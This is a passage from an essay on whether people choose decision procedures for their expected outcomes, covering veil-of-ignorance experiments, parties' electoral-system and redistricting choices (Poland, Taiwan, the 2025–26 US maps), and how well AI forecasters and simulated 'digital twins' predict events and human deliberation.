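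Other experiments ask people to choose principles for sharing resources. Rawls expected people behind a veil of ignorance to put the worst-off first, while Harsanyi expected them to maximise the total. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, reviewed earlier laboratory studies and reported that a veil tends to make people give the worst-off more priority. But when Frohlich and colleagues hid people's positions, they found support for a mixed principle that guarantees a minimum and gives weight to maximising the total.

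Weidinger and colleagues then ran five online studies of their own, with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three computer players, which the researchers usually presented as human. Some positions in the game produced much larger harvests than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or maximise the group's total harvest, which meant helping those who had the best positions. Some participants knew their position when they chose, and others did not. Everyone saw a bar chart of the harvests that each option would produce.

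In four of the five studies, people who did not know their position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. In the two largest, with about 890 participants each, hiding the position multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6 and 2.2. An increase of 2.6 times would turn an even split into 72% against 28%. The estimated effect was larger in two smaller studies, but much less precise.

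In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The original wording, which mentioned the "most disadvantaged" players, may have contributed to the earlier result, although the sample of 235 people may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Participants mentioned fairness more often in explaining their choices when they didn't know their position. In the first study, these mentions accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This suggests that people weren't only insuring themselves against a bad position. But they explained their choices after making them, and anyone who had just helped the worst-off might describe the choice as fair.

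To test whether these choices lasted, the researchers also gave participants new positions after the game and asked them to choose again. Some people who had benefited from helping the worst-off now stood to lose from it. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their position stuck with the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

The veil may not have caused all of this difference. People who knew they were badly off had a selfish reason to help the worst-off, and that reason disappeared when they moved to a better position. Those who chose without knowing their position were less likely to have acted on that reason, but about a third of them still abandoned the principle once it no longer favoured them.

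Weidinger and colleagues' participants did not know their own position, but they knew what results each rule would produce. They could therefore choose impartially and still pick a rule for its results, rather than endorse it neutrally in advance.

### How much of the choice depends on the result

In these experiments, self-interest mattered most when people could predict from their own position what they would get under a rule. It accounted for more than 80% of choices in Hoffmann and Renes's comparisons with automatic rejection and in Engelmann and Grüner's proposals with at least €1 at stake. Bol and colleagues, whose subjects could predict much less, could not confirm an effect.

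Much of what remains also depends on results. The subjects who gave up €1 so that somebody else might gain €14, and the egalitarians who favoured approval voting, would have had a reason to choose differently if the results had been different. The best evidence that people value a procedure for its own sake comes from Weber's subjects, who preferred proportional power by 63% to 37% when it made practically no difference to their earnings. A majority of that size might disappear if a forecast gave people a strong reason to choose the other way.

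Most of the laboratory subjects were students playing for a few euros. Larger stakes would probably make people more self-interested, as they did among Engelmann and Grüner's subjects. The sessions lasted about an hour, so subjects didn't have years under a rule to learn who usually wins.

Money is also a poor substitute for moral conviction in these experiments. A subject who cares about others may give up the result that pays best. But in the dispute over settling the stars, members of Group B may want humanity to stay because they think it would be best for everyone, so an unselfish member would have as much reason as a selfish one to choose whichever procedure will yield Y.

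## How parties choose electoral systems and district maps

Political parties have far more at stake in a choice of rules than students playing for a few euros. They also know more about their position, because they have polls, past results and staff who study both. In most democracies, they write the election law they compete under. If people choose rules for the results they expect, parties should be especially likely to do so.

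### The seat-maximising model

An electoral system turns votes into seats. Under plurality, the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its seat, which usually gives large parties a larger share of seats than of votes. Under proportional representation (PR), each party's share of seats roughly matches its share of votes. Political scientists long took these systems as given and studied their effects on parties. In *Models of electoral system change*, Benoit (2004) instead examined how parties shape the systems.

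In Benoit's model, parties want as many seats as possible. If *E*<sub>i</sub>(R) is the number of seats that party *i* expects under the current system R, the party backs a new system R′ whenever *E*<sub>i</sub>(R′) > *E*<sub>i</sub>(R). The law changes when every party in a coalition with the power to change it expects more seats under the same alternative.

Suppose a 100-member parliament, elected by plurality, is voting by simple majority on whether to adopt proportional representation.

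| | Blue | Green | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats now | 48 | 40 | 12 |
| Expected under plurality | 58 | 34 | 8 |
| Expected under PR | 42 | 36 | 22 |

Green gains only two seats from reform, but that is enough for it to vote with Gold, and PR passes with their 52 votes. Suppose that a new poll shows Green gaining on Blue before the vote. Green now expects 38 seats under PR, which is more than it expected before, but 45 under plurality. It sides with Blue without anyone in the party having to change their mind about which system is fairer, and reform fails by 88 votes to 12.

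The model uses the formula for groups A, B and C, with the merit scores set to zero and the stakes measured in seats. Riker argued that people's tastes in policy carry over to institutions, and in this model parties prefer the electoral law that wins them more seats. The model also explains why electoral laws last. If reform needed a two-thirds majority, Green and Gold could not pass it under either poll, and the parliament would keep a system that 52 of its members wanted to replace.

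Benoit set out what evidence would confirm or disconfirm the model. The evidence would count against it if parties often voted for systems they expected to give them fewer seats, or if coalitions with both the power and the motive to change the law regularly left it unchanged.

### Ruling parties under threat

In a 1999 article that Wikisum's *Boix* quotes and summarises, the political scientist Carles Boix used the history of the developed democracies to work out when ruling parties would want to change the electoral system. They keep a system that benefits them as long as the electorate stays much the same. New voters or new opinions can upset this, as when European countries extended the vote to working men and socialist parties grew. The ruling parties' response depends on how strong the new parties are and whether the old parties' voters can unite against them.

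Suppose socialists have 40% of the vote in a typical district and two older parties have 35% and 25%. Under plurality rule, supporters of the smaller old party can see that only the larger one can beat the socialists, and if enough of them switch, it wins. But if the old parties have 30% each, their supporters don't know which party to abandon, and the socialists may win almost everywhere. Both old parties then have reason to adopt proportional representation (PR), which guarantees each about 30% of the seats. Boix found that old parties moved to PR when the new parties were strong and no old party was dominant, but not otherwise.

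In 1985 France's governing Socialists, who expected heavy losses in the following year's election, replaced the two-round system with proportional representation. The right still won narrowly in 1986 and soon restored the old system. One minister, Michel Rocard, resigned over the switch, so not everyone in the party put winning seats first.

Colomer (2005), in *It's parties that choose electoral systems*, tested a similar idea on 219 elections in 87 countries since the nineteenth century. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger had popularized the claim that plurality produces two large parties and PR produces many. Colomer argued that the influence mainly runs the other way, because existing parties choose the system that will preserve their position. Political scientists usually count parties by dividing 1 by the sum of the parties' squared shares, so a tiny party adds little to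 the count. Four equal parties count as 4, while Blue, Green and Gold, with their present seats, count as about 2.5.

Colomer found that countries dominated by a few parties tended to establish majority systems. Countries that adopted proportional representation (PR) generally had many parties already, so PR cannot have first created them. Colomer also proposed that parties' strategic choices produce a general trend towards PR over time. Under the model, such a trend could arise because once PR has given small parties a large share of the seats, it is hard to assemble a majority that would gain from returning to a majority system.

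These comparisons fit the seat-maximising model, but they show only which parties existed and which systems countries adopted, not what the parties expected. A country divided by religion, language and class may have many parties, and its people may also think it fair for each group to have its own representatives. The divisions would then lead to PR even if no party had calculated how many seats it would win. A better test would compare each party's vote on the law with its own seat forecast.

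### Polish parties and their polls

Such a test was possible in Poland because its parties changed the electoral law before every election in the decade after communism. Benoit and Hayden (2004), in *Institutional change and persistence*, studied five of these episodes between 1989 and 2001. They used opinion polls, records of parliamentary votes, transcripts from the constitutional committee and interviews with the politicians who designed the laws. From these they worked out how many seats each party expected under each proposal, and compared that with the party's position on it. A party's support for a law closely followed how it expected the law to affect its own seats, and the link grew more consistent over time.

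Polish politicians' positions tracked their seat prospects more closely with each election, as one would expect if they cared about seats but were at first poor at predicting them. There would be no obvious reason for this trend if they had cared mainly about fairness. Hoffmann and Renes's laboratory subjects likewise seemed to learn from experience what each rule paid. But Poland is a single country with young parties, and a politician who already likes a law may persuade himself that it will help his party. Polls are a useful check on this, since politicians do not control the results.

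The change before the 2001 election shows how technical such choices can be. The Democratic Left Alliance, descended from the communist party, was far ahead in the polls, and its opponents replaced the formula for allotting seats under PR. The old D'Hondt formula divides each party's vote in a district by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the highest results. The new one, a modified version of the Sainte-Laguë formula, divides by 1.4, 3, 5, 7 and so on, which makes it harder for a party to win several seats in the same district.

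Suppose five parties have 44%, 20%, 14%, 12% and 10% of the vote in a district with seven seats. D'Hondt's formula gives them 4, 1, 1, 1 and 0 seats. The modified Sainte-Laguë formula gives them 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 from the same votes, so the largest party loses its majority.

In the election, the Alliance and its partner won 216 of the 460 seats, fifteen short of a majority. The reformers had been right to fear the Alliance, but their change did not protect all of them. Two of the parties behind it, Solidarity Electoral Action and the Freedom Union, won too few votes to enter parliament. The new parliament later brought back D'Hondt's formula.

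### When parties misjudge their prospects

Other parties have made much worse mistakes. In early 1989 Poland's communist government agreed with the opposition movement Solidarity to hold a partly free election. The deal reserved 65% of the seats in the lower house, the Sejm, for the communists and their allies. Solidarity could compete for the other 161 seats and for all 100 seats in a new Senate. Candidates for the Senate had to win a majority of the vote or a runoff.

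In Poland's 1989 election, Solidarity won all 161 seats it was allowed to contest in the Sejm, the lower house, and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. Majority rule made the communists' defeat in the Senate far worse, because it gives no seats to a party with a third of the vote in every province, while proportional representation would give that party about a third of the seats. Within months, two of the communists' allied parties changed sides, and Poland had its first non-communist prime minister in over four decades. The political scientist Marek Kaminski has argued that the communists agreed to the election because they greatly overestimated their support.

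An accurate forecast would probably have prevented this agreement. The communists accepted the procedure because they expected to do well under it, and Solidarity because it offered a real chance to compete.

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had much more information when it made the mistake of accepting a new electoral system. Chang and Chang (2009), in *Rational Choices and Irrational Results*, asked why the party accepted a system under which it won 36% of the vote in 2008 but only 24% of the seats. The DPP could have blocked the change in either of the two bodies that had to approve it, because amending the constitution needed a three-quarters majority and the party held about 40% of the seats in each.

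Taiwan used to elect several legislators from each district. Each voter had one vote, and the seats went to the candidates with the most votes. Critics blamed this system for corruption and for setting members of the same party against each other. The parties broadly agreed to replace it with a mixed system, in which some members are elected one per district and others from party lists, but they disagreed on how to combine the two. In a German-style system, list seats make up for a party's losses in the districts, while in a Japanese-style system the two sets of seats are separate.

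A party can win far fewer seats under a Japanese-style system than under a German-style one. Taiwan adopted the Japanese-style system, with 73 district seats and 34 list seats, plus six seats for indigenous peoples. Suppose a party wins 36% of the vote but only 13 districts. Taiwan's system gives it about 12 list seats, for a total of 25. A German-style system would top it up to 36% of the 107 district and list seats, or about 39.

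In 1994, Taiwan's governing Kuomintang (KMT) proposed a Japanese-style system with 80% of the seats in districts. The DPP, then in opposition, insisted on a German-style system with half the seats allotted by PR. Chang and Chang used the Gallagher index to measure how far each proposal would have departed from proportionality. The index is the square root of half the sum of the squared gaps between parties' vote shares and seat shares. The 1995 election scored 4.05 under the old system and 7.89 in their simulation of the KMT's plan. In 2008, the DPP's 12-point gap alone would have produced a score of about 8.5.

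By 2004 the DPP was in government. It dropped its old proposal, suggested its own version of a Japanese-style system, and agreed with the KMT and the People First Party on the version that Taiwan adopted. Chang and Chang used earlier election results and a computer simulation to estimate how many seats the DPP could reasonably have expected. They concluded that the party's choice was rational, given its experience in earlier elections, its victory in the 2004 presidential election, and its belief that the KMT and the People First Party would compete with each other.

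That last belief was crucial. If the DPP has 40% of the vote in a district, the KMT 35% and the People First Party 25%, the DPP wins. If one of the other two stands aside and its voters back its ally, the DPP loses by 60% to 40%. The new system gave the DPP's opponents a strong reason to cooperate, and they did. The DPP had also read too much into its presidential victory and won fewer votes than it expected from its traditional side of politics. Its forecast may have been reasonable given how the parties behaved under the old rules, but the new rules changed that behaviour.

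### What the mistakes imply for the model

Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman argued in *Strategic Fools* (2005) that parties choosing electoral rules under extreme uncertainty try to act strategically but often cannot, because they know too little about how many votes they and their rivals will win. Such uncertainty was common in countries that had just extended the vote or emerged from dictatorship. On this view, the electoral system a party chooses may not be the one that would have served it best.

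Britain's Liberals may be another example. In 1917 an all-party conference recommended PR for the larger towns. The House of Commons rejected it, although the Liberals had won the most seats at the last election. In 1924 they won about 18% of the vote but only 40 of the 615 seats.

Mistakes like these show that parties don't always end up with the systems that give them the most seats, but they are consistent with Benoit's model, which is about the seats that parties expect. In the example, Green would still vote for PR if its poll were badly wrong. If Chang and Chang are right, the Taiwanese case even supports the model, because the DPP abandoned a position it had held for a decade once it thought another system would suit it better.

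However, this defence becomes too easy if researchers infer a party's beliefs from how it voted, because then no vote could count against the model. They need separate evidence of those beliefs, which Benoit and Hayden had from polls, transcripts and interviews. Chang and Chang's simulation is weaker evidence, because it shows what the DPP could reasonably have expected, not what its leaders thought. The DPP was also under pressure from voters. In a magazine survey in 2000, 63% of Taiwanese said that legislators did not speak for the public, and cutting the number of legislators was popular. A party might accept an unfavourable law because it fears that the votes lost by blocking reform would hurt it more than the seats lost under the law. But Chang and Chang noted that a desire for clean politics can't explain why the DPP moved from the German-style to the Japanese-style system, since the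 two differ only in how they allot seats.

These cases suggest that a forecast can influence a party's choice of procedure even if it is wrong, as long as the party believes it. Parties that know their forecasts are poor are still behind a veil of uncertainty, but parties that are confident in a wrong forecast behave much like parties with a correct one.

### Uncertainty between two large parties

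Uncertainty that parties recognise can have a different effect. In *An Economic Model of Strategic Electoral Rule Choice Under Uncertainty*, Matakos and Xefteris (2011) modelled a parliament with two large parties, either of which might win the next election, and smaller ones that cannot. They assumed that a party values extra seats only until it has a majority and can govern alone.

Suppose each large party will get between 30% and 50% of the vote, with every share in that range equally likely, and the small parties will get 20% between them. Under PR neither large party can win a majority, and each expects 40% of the seats. If governing alone is worth 1 to a party, and having no majority is worth its share of the seats, then PR is worth 0.4 to each large party.

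The two parties could instead give a bonus of just over a sixth of the seats to whichever of them comes first, and divide the rest in proportion to votes. Even a winner with 40% of the vote would then have a bare majority. The loser would get about 29% of the seats on average. Each party has an even chance of winning, so the rule would be worth about 0.65 to each, and both would vote for it. The small parties' share of the seats would fall from 20% to less than 17%.

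If a trusted forecaster announced which large party would win, the other would expect 29% of the seats with the bonus and 35% without it, and would withdraw its support. So uncertainty helps people agree here too, as Buchanan and Tullock said. But Buchanan and Tullock had everyone's consent in mind, while this agreement needs only the two large parties and comes at the expense of the small ones. The small parties don't face this uncertainty because they already know they will never get the bonus, and a forecast would protect them by ending the large parties' agreement.

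Matakos and Xefteris found that the deal also depends on how close the two parties' views are. A party that cares about policy as well as office will worry about what its rival would do with a majority. In this example, the deal fails if a party would lose more than about 0.49, or nearly half the value of governing alone, when its rival governs. Matakos and Xefteris pointed to Italy and Greece, where deep ideological divisions long prevented parties from replacing PR. When parties are that far apart, keeping PR helps protect each from the other governing alone.

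### Reforms that never happen

The political scientist Jean-Benoit Pilet has objected that electoral reform is rarer than the model implies. The number of seats that parties expect to win changes constantly with the polls, so coalitions that would gain from reform should form quite often. Yet many countries have kept the same basic system for generations.

The parties with the power to change an electoral system are usually those that have done well under it. Canada's Liberals, then the third-largest party in parliament, promised that the 2015 election would be the last under plurality voting. They won 184 of the 338 seats with just under 40% of the vote, and in 2017 they dropped the promise, saying that there was no consensus on an alternative. That may have been true, but a party is likely to try less hard to find consensus when the existing system has just given it a majority.

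Reform also has drawbacks that the simple model leaves out. Green would gain two seats from PR, but it might lose more than that if voters thought it was rigging the rules. Its members would have to learn to campaign in a new way, and some would lose their own seats even if the party gained overall. Parties that agree on replacing the present system may disagree on what to put in its place. Uncertainty can also deter reform, since a party that might gain or lose ten seats may well prefer a system it understands, even if its expected gain from changing is slightly above zero. Adding enough of these factors to the model can explain why reform is rare, but it also makes the model's predictions less definite.

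Values may also explain why reforms fail and why some succeed. Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Jeffrey Karp surveyed politicians in four democracies and reported in 2006 that self-interest, ideology and attitudes to democracy all shaped the politicians' views of electoral institutions. These influences are hard to separate, because a small party that campaigns for PR on principle would also win more seats under it. The clearest evidence for values would come from parties that support a system under which they would lose seats.

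The British Labour Party may have accepted fewer seats in the new Scottish Parliament as insurance against its main rival, the Scottish National Party, as the polarised parties do in Matakos and Xefteris's model. Labour had won 56 of Scotland's 72 Westminster seats in 1997 with under half of the vote, and could have expected to dominate a parliament elected by plurality. It chose a mixed system instead. In 1999 it won 53 of the 73 districts but only 56 of the 129 seats, and had to govern in coalition with the Liberal Democrats. The system also made it much harder for the Scottish National Party, which wanted independence, ever to win a majority alone. However, Labour had agreed on a proportional system with the Liberal Democrats and others while the Conservatives governed in London, and many of its members thought it was fair.

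Parties do not always control the decision. In 1993 New Zealanders voted in a referendum to replace plurality with a German-style mixed system, although many leading politicians in both main parties opposed it. Chang and Chang noted that party preferences may have had relatively little influence there. Benoit's model describes what parties do when they have the power to change the law, so it explains little about cases in which voters decide instead.

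### The Texas and California maps

A district map is also a rule for turning votes into seats, and American politicians can change it much more easily than the electoral system. Each district elects one member of the US House of Representatives by plurality. States redraw their districts after the census every ten years, and in most states the legislature draws them. A party can gerrymander the map, or draw it to its own advantage, by packing many of its opponents into a few districts, where their extra votes are wasted, and spreading the rest thinly over districts it expects to win.

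Software has made drawing district maps far more precise. A mapmaker can load past election results for every precinct, move a boundary on the screen and see at once how the new district would have voted in any recent contest. The software can also generate thousands of alternative maps for comparison. It can forecast in great detail where each party's voters will be, but its forecast of how many there will be at the next election is much less certain.

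An efficient gerrymander leaves little room for error. Suppose Republicans have 55% of the vote in a state with ten equal districts and are considering a new map.

| | Old map | New map |
|---|---|---|
| Republican share of the vote | 65% in six districts, 40% in four | 57% in nine districts, 37% in one |
| Republican seats if the forecast is right | 6 | 9 |
| Seats after a 6-point fall in every district | 6 | 9 |
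| Seats after an 8-point fall in every district | 6 | 0 |

The new map gains the party three seats if its support holds up reasonably well and loses it six if it doesn't. Let *q* be the probability that support falls by more than seven points, but not by so much that the old map would fail too. The party then expects 9(1 − *q*) seats under the new map, which is more than the old map's six whenever *q* is below one-third. A party that cares only about expected seats would therefore adopt the new map even if it thought there was a 30% chance of losing all six. American commentators call a gerrymander that backfires in this way a dummymander.

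In 2025 President Donald Trump urged Republican states to redraw their maps without waiting for the next census. He said of Texas, "Just a very simple redrawing, we pick up five seats" (Cameron 2026, *Why Republican redistricting flopped*). The Texas legislature adopted a map in August 2025 that targeted five Democratic-held seats. California's Democratic legislature responded with a map meant to gain the party five seats. Florida, North Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama also drew new maps that Republicans hoped would help them. Republican leaders and strategists hoped for a net gain of about 15 seats nationwide, before California's map reduced that figure.

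Most of these politicians were open about their aim. They had little legal reason to hide it, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that federal courts cannot hear complaints that a map is unfair to a political party. Some still gave neutral reasons. The chairman of the Florida Republicans told Cameron that his state's map reflected "major population changes" since 2020 and an undercount in the census. Those reasons could justify redrawing the map, but they do not explain why the new lines weakened Democrats in four districts. The same doubt applies to Group A's appeal to fairness after the forecast.

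Courts and voters could each block or allow a map. In November 2025 a federal court blocked the Texas map because it had probably sorted voters by race, but in early December the Supreme Court allowed the state to use it. In Utah, opponents of the existing map won a court case that led to a new Democratic-leaning district in Salt Lake City. Then, in April 2026, the Supreme Court greatly weakened the Voting Rights Act, which had protected districts where minority voters could elect their preferred candidates. According to *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026), this ruling ensured that the national map would favour Republicans. Florida's new map followed within days.

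California's politicians needed voters' approval to replace the state's congressional map, because an independent commission had drawn it. In November 2025 about 64% of voters agreed to set it aside. Many of them had probably supported the commission in principle, but Texas had redrawn its own map to favor Republicans, and a party loses seats if it keeps neutral rules when its opponent doesn't.

Indiana was an exception. Republicans held 40 of the 50 seats in its state senate, and Trump pressed them to adopt a map that could have given their party two more seats in Congress. In December 2025, 21 Republican senators joined the Democrats to defeat it. Some may have acted on principle and others because their constituents disliked the plan. The vote shows that a party may turn down seats even when it can predict the gain and has the votes to secure it. It does not show that politicians ignore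 their own interests, because a state senator gains little personally from an extra Republican in Washington.

### The November 2026 results

In June 2026 ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* reported the Associated Press's judgment that the contest over the maps had ended. Before the election, Nicholas Stephanopoulos, a law professor at Harvard, estimated that the new maps made Republicans favourites in roughly nine more seats.

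Voters then turned sharply against the Republicans, and Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats, their highest total since 2008. Cameron compared early results in nine redrawn districts with the last ratings by the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, which had considered each district a toss-up or more likely to go to the Democrats.

| District | Rating on the eve of the election | Democratic margin (percentage points) |
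|---|---|---|
| Florida 14th | Toss-up | 5.3 |
| Florida 22nd | Toss-up | 3.8 |
| Florida 25th | Leaning Democratic | 4.6 |
| North Carolina 1st | Toss-up | 2.4 |
| Ohio 1st | Likely Democratic | 11.5 |
| Ohio 9th | Leaning Democratic | 5.4 |
| Texas 28th | Likely Democratic | 36.2 |
| Texas 34th | Leaning Democratic | 15.8 |
| Texas 35th | Toss-up | 14.8 |

Democrats won all nine. The races were not independent, because the same national mood affected every district. If they had been, the chance of Democrats winning all four toss-ups would have been one in sixteen. The shared mood is also why a gerrymander can fail in many places at once. The largest surprises were in Texas, where Democrats won a district rated a toss-up by almost 15 points. The table leaves out redrawn districts that Cook expected Republicans to win, so it cannot show how the new maps did overall.

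Texas Republicans won only one of the five seats they had targeted and lost two they already held (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026, *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation*). Much of the plan had depended on Latino voters. The man who drew the map told Birenbaum that the goal had been to make the targeted seats "winnable under the right circumstances" (Birenbaum, 2026, *How Texas Republicans’ 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short*). By that account, he had forecast the results under good conditions and left others to judge how likely those conditions were.

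Two days after the election, ABC News' *Who won the redistricting war?* reported that the Democrats appeared to be the winners so far, having kept seats that Republicans had redrawn to win. The network also projected that Democrats would win California's 48th district, one of the five that the state's map had targeted.

Judging whether Republicans were wise to redraw the maps means comparing the results with those the old maps would have produced. These verdicts instead compare them with what the party had hoped for, or with the seats it had held before. A party that loses one seat in a terrible year has still gained from a new map if it would have lost four under the old one. Kosuke Imai, a Harvard political scientist, had predicted before the election that Republicans might lose seats but would do worse without redistricting. Rakich's analysis of the results suggested that they won several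 more seats nationwide than they would have under the 2024 maps, and that the new maps helped them in both Texas and Florida. North Carolina was the only state where he thought the party might have produced a dummymander.

Republicans were therefore badly wrong about how many seats they would win, but apparently right in most places about which map would give them more. A party choosing between two maps only needs to judge which will give it more seats, which is much easier than predicting how many it will win. Most of what the mapmakers failed to foresee, such as the national swing against their party, would have lost them seats under either map.

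## How well AI can predict what people will conclude

Republican mapmakers could use past election results for every precinct. Nobody has such records for long moral deliberation, so predicting its conclusions would require either great general skill at forecasting or good models of the participants. AI systems have recently become about as good as the best human forecasters at predicting events, but they are much less reliable at predicting how people change their minds.

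### Contests between AI and human forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems estimate probabilities for about fifty questions about future events. In spring 2026 humans took the top two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Cup, ahead of two people and two more bots, de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). AI systems finished first and second when the season ended in September. No AI had won the Cup before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Luck strongly affects who wins a contest with only about fifty questions, so the result is better evidence that the leading bots have caught up with the best people than that they have overtaken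 them.

Metaculus also compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. If the bots gave probability *b* to what happened and the professionals gave it *h*, the bots score 100 × ln(*b*/*h*) on that question, so equal forecasts score zero. Because the score is logarithmic, confident mistakes lose many points. For example, if the professionals gave 50% to what happened, bots that gave it 90% gain 59 points, while bots that gave it 10% lose 161.

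*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score in each season. The last column below converts each score into a probability, for a question on which the professionals gave a 70% chance to what happened.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
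| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

On ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best AI systems score 68.8 and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, score 68.9. Ordinary people score 62.8, and language models with no special tuning score a little over 61. As Harford explained in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, while one who is always certain and always right scores 100. Apart from an adjustment for difficulty, the score is 100 minus the root-mean-square error in percentage points, so a forecaster who answers 90% every time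 and is right nine times in ten scores 70.

The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warns in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the comparison grows less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a forecasting firm with a commercial interest in the matter, objects that sports databases and climate records can answer many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its clients, it argues, bring new situations with little data. A ten-year assembly on settling other star systems would also be a new situation with little data.

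### From events to the results of a procedure

Questions in forecasting contests usually have a clear answer within a few months, so forecasters soon learn from their mistakes. A forecaster who specialised in assemblies that last ten years would wait ten years to find out whether their first forecast was right. MacAskill's long reflection might take ten thousand years and would happen only once, so forecasters would have no earlier case to learn from.

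Choosing between procedures P and Q also requires conditional forecasts of what the assembly will conclude if humanity adopts P and what the panel will conclude if humanity adopts Q. Only one of these forecasts can ever be checked. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

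Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show how a procedure affects the outcome. Suppose humanity would adopt the ten-year assembly only if most people were already cautious, and cautious people tend to want to stay at home. A forecaster could then correctly predict that an assembly, if adopted, would probably choose Y, although the assembly itself did nothing to favour Y. Voters need to know what the same population would conclude under each procedure. The institute is studying causal forecasts of this kind with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing exactly one thing, which nobody can do with a society's moral deliberation.

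Forecasting skill also seems to fail where the past is a poor guide. Alexander noted that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI had solved one by November. Forecasters would have little more precedent to draw on for a reflection that used new technology to change how people think.

### Simulating individual people

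A forecaster might do better by modelling the participants. A team led by Joon Sung Park interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each interview to a language model, and had the model answer survey questions as that person would. People don't always repeat their answers, so the team surveyed the participants again two weeks later and used their consistency as the standard. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that the simulations reached 85% of that standard. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for instance, the simulations would get 68% right. Simulations given only demographic facts reached about 70% of the standard, so the interviews added roughly 15 points.

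This is an impressive record of what people think now. But in two weeks people can forget what they answered, and they usually don't have time to reconsider it. A reflection procedure is supposed to change people's answers, so a simulation that perfectly reproduced their present opinions could still be wrong about what they would conclude.

Predicting answers to new questions is harder. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 preregistered studies that compared people with their "digital twins", language models given extensive records of each person's earlier answers. Across 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article, the correlation between a twin's answers and its human counterpart's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

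A simulation can score high on accuracy and still miss how people differ. The researchers measured accuracy as one minus the ratio of the average error to the range of the scale. Suppose five people answer 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and five answer 5, while all ten of their digital twins answer 4. The average error is one point on a range of six, so the twins are 83% accurate, and their average is exactly right. But their answers don't show who disagrees with whom. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which reviews such work, points out that matching a population's summary figures does not guarantee matching the differences between its members.

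Too little variety among simulated voters also distorts predictions about votes. Suppose people rate settling the stars from 0 to 10, their ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 5.5, and anyone above 5 votes for it. If the standard deviation is 2.5, about 58% vote in favour. If the simulated voters have the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.5, about 84% do. A narrow win then looks like a consensus, and a forecaster may badly underestimate the chance of the other result.

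### Predicting how experiments change people

To forecast a deliberation, a model has to predict how opinions respond to new arguments and information. Social scientists measure these responses in experiments, where the treatment effect is the difference in opinion between people who receive an intervention and people who do not.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tests language models on 3,068 effects from 39 papers. The models received only the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, and the results came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. The models' errors were small, but effects in economics are often small too, so a forecast of no effect would often come close as well. The ranges the models gave contained the true effect about as often as they should have, and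 were wider for effects that were harder to predict. This makes the forecasts more useful to voters than uniformly confident ones would be, because voters can see which forecasts are more likely to be wrong.

Simulating the participants one by one is riskier. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li (2026) had three language models simulate the responses to an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, then measured how realistic the responses looked and how well they predicted the treatment effects. Realism and predictive accuracy were only weakly correlated, and choosing the models, prompts or target populations that gave the most realistic responses sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. Two further experiments in 12 and 27 countries showed the same pattern. The mismatch was larger for what people did than for what they thought,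 apparently because the models predicted changes in behaviour from changes in attitude.

A simulation can predict people's original opinions correctly but not how an argument changes them, or the reverse. Suppose an argument raises support for a policy from 50% to 60%. A simulation that predicts a fall from 50% to 45% gets the original opinions right but the direction of change wrong. One that predicts a rise from 70% to 80% overestimates original support by 20 points but predicts the 10-point rise correctly. A forecaster of deliberation has to get both right, because the conclusion depends on people's original opinions and on how those opinions change.

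### Predicting deliberation

The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, is the closest existing thing to a small reflection procedure. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups to talk and question experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinions often shift substantially.

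The average change in opinion leaves out much of how individuals move. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three large deliberative polls and finds that participants changed places relative to one another rather than just shifting together. If everyone had moved five points towards X, a forecaster who knew the first survey and the average shift could have predicted each person's final opinion. Because people changed places, the first survey is a weaker guide. The support that people heard in their discussions strongly predicted how their opinions changed, especially when it came with good reasons, but a forecaster cannot know before a discussion what people will hear in it.

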